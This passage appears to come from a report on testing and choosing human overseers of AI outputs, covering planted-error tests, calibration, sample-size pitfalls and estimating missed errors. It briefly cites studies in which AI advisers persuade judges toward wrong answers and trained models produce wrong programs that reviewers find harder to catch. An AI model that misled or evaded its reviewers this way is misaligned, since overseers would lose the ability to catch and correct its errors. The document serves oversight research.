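Organisations may comply on paper without having anyone who can catch an error. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart as evidence of competent oversight. Regulators could use checklists instead, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that these may not show whether oversight reduces risk. An overseer can attend the training, be told about overtrust and have a working stop button, but still approve whatever the system recommends.

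*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at how often overseers reject the AI's outputs, why they do so and how much time they spend, but adds that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight. If an AI is wrong one time in ten, a reviewer who rejects a tenth of its answers at random has the same rejection rate as one who rejects every wrong answer and nothing else.

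### A test for choosing overseers

An organisation can tell those two reviewers apart by planting known errors. Each candidate first answers a question and states their confidence, then hears the AI argue for an answer and decides again. The AI should sometimes defend the truth and sometimes a falsehood, and sometimes agree with the candidate. If it always disagreed, the organisation could not learn whether candidates can spot their own errors.

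The results give each candidate's helpful switch rate, harmful switch rate and catch rate. They also show calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. Suppose two people are each right 75% of the time, but one always claims 75% confidence and the other 95%. The first has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.19 against 0.23. The second would do more harm on a panel that weights votes by confidence, and would refer fewer doubtful cases to an expert.

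The test has to be fairly long. If a candidate starts right on half of 100 questions, and the AI argues for the wrong answer on half of those, only 25 questions measure the harmful switch rate. If the true rate is 30%, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere between 12% and 48%. Testing more candidates makes luck a bigger problem. If 100 people all had a true rate of 30%, the ten with the lowest measured rates would average about 14% and look like excellent judges. On a second test, they would average about 30%.

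After the first round, candidates should learn which answers were right and where the arguments went wrong. They should then take a second test on new questions, because they might simply remember the answers to the old ones. In the experiments with a persuasive adviser, feedback protected people from an adviser who had been wrong but seemed to make them more trusting of one who had been right. The second test should therefore include an AI with an excellent record that makes a few serious mistakes.

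Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any method of oversight with simply deferring to the model. A candidate who ends up less accurate than the AI might still be useful for catching its errors, but not for improving its answers. Giving some domain experts the same test would also help, because the recruitment exercise would then provide a direct comparison of novices and experts, which researchers have mostly not made.

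Testing should continue after hiring, since real work contains far fewer errors than an entrance test. If an organisation plants one error in every 50 items, a reviewer has to read 1,250 items to encounter 25 planted errors. Someone must keep track of these errors and remove them before anyone acts on the results. Reviewers should know that some errors are planted, but not where, which may also help them stay alert.

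### Whether judging skill can be taught, and whether it transfers

Some evidence suggests that judges differ in lasting skill, which screening could pick out. In the hidden-text debates, some judges were consistently better than others, and the people who took Claude's quiz varied in how often they were misled by more than luck would explain. But the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers before doing their research scored about the same as one another, so a screening test in that format might reveal few differences between candidates.

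Irving and Askell suggest comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, people with more time, or known experts. Agreement with other judges is the easiest of these to measure because it needs no answer key, and Khan and colleagues used it when they cut their group from 30 to 21. Their final test included only the people who stayed, so it cannot show how much the screening helped. Screening by agreement also risks removing people who avoid an error that most of the group makes.

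The best evidence that judgement can be taught comes from forecasting, where brief training in probability still improved people's accuracy one or two years later. The evidence is thinner for judges of AI arguments, since the trial of doctors trained to use AI in Pakistan had no untrained group for comparison. Irving and Askell list other methods to try, including practice, peer review and argument mapping, in which people diagram how claims support or undermine each other. AISI asks whether raters can learn how long to spend on each choice. In theory, they should decide quickly on very easy questions and on very hard ones, where more thought would not help.

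It is unclear whether a good judge in one field would be good in another. Irving and Askell consider this transfer essential if people are to trust debate on questions with no other source of truth. They think skill at evaluating arguments might carry over even though domain knowledge often does not, but they had no results showing this. The experiments on sitting judges suggest that professional discipline protects against some distractions but not others.

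Evidence from AI judges suggests that an overseer's ability can vary with the kind of question. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) had two models attempt each task three times before relying on them as judges. The larger, more expensive model solved a task about intervals only once, and as a judge it praised a bug that rested on the same misconception as its failed attempts. The smaller model solved the task every time and was not fooled by the bug. Neither model could solve a task about durations, and having the judge commit to its own answer first made its judging of that task worse. The test cost about 3 pence for the small model and 15 pence for the large one. Testing people costs far more, but it still makes sense to check whether an overseer can handle a particular kind of question before trusting a general reputation for good judgement.

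### Errors that a test may miss

An organisation can plant only errors that somebody has already recognised, but the most dangerous errors may be those that every reviewer has missed. Training the model makes this worse. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, programmers found the model's wrong programs harder to detect after training. The problem is greatest for what *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

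The test can at least use better errors, such as mistakes that a model made and that came to light only later, or wrong answers from a separate model trained to write ones that pass review. Organisations can also estimate how many errors reviewers are missing. Suppose two people check the same work independently. One finds 30 errors and the other finds 20, including 12 that the first also found. The first person caught 60% of the second person's errors, which suggests that their 30 errors are about 60% of a total of 50. Together they found 38, so about 12 remain. If both tend to miss the same errors, the true number is higher, which is another reason to pair people with different backgrounds.

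Irving and Askell had a related worry about using human debaters in such tests. People may lie badly because they dislike lying or lack practice, so a judge who catches their lies might not catch an AI's. They thought comparisons would be more reliable than absolute scores. A 70% catch rate on planted errors is weak evidence of the catch rate on real ones, but a group that clearly outperforms another on several kinds of planted error will probably do so on real errors too. This inference could fail if one group had only learned to recognise the planted kind.

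Experts may also share the mistaken beliefs of their field. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or put great effort into unproductive ones. Science has generally corrected itself over time, but less effectively where hypotheses are hard to verify, as in psychology. An AI that defends the orthodox answer would persuade a panel of like-minded experts even if that answer were wrong.

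Replacing the experts with novices would not necessarily help, because novices and the AI learn the same orthodoxy from textbooks and websites. It would be better to recruit experts from rival schools of thought and neighbouring fields, and to ask dissenters to write down their reasons before the vote. Experts also usually write the answer key for the test, so a candidate who correctly rejected a mistaken consensus would lose marks. Some of the questions should therefore have answers that events have settled, such as whether a drug worked in a later trial or a bridge design held up.
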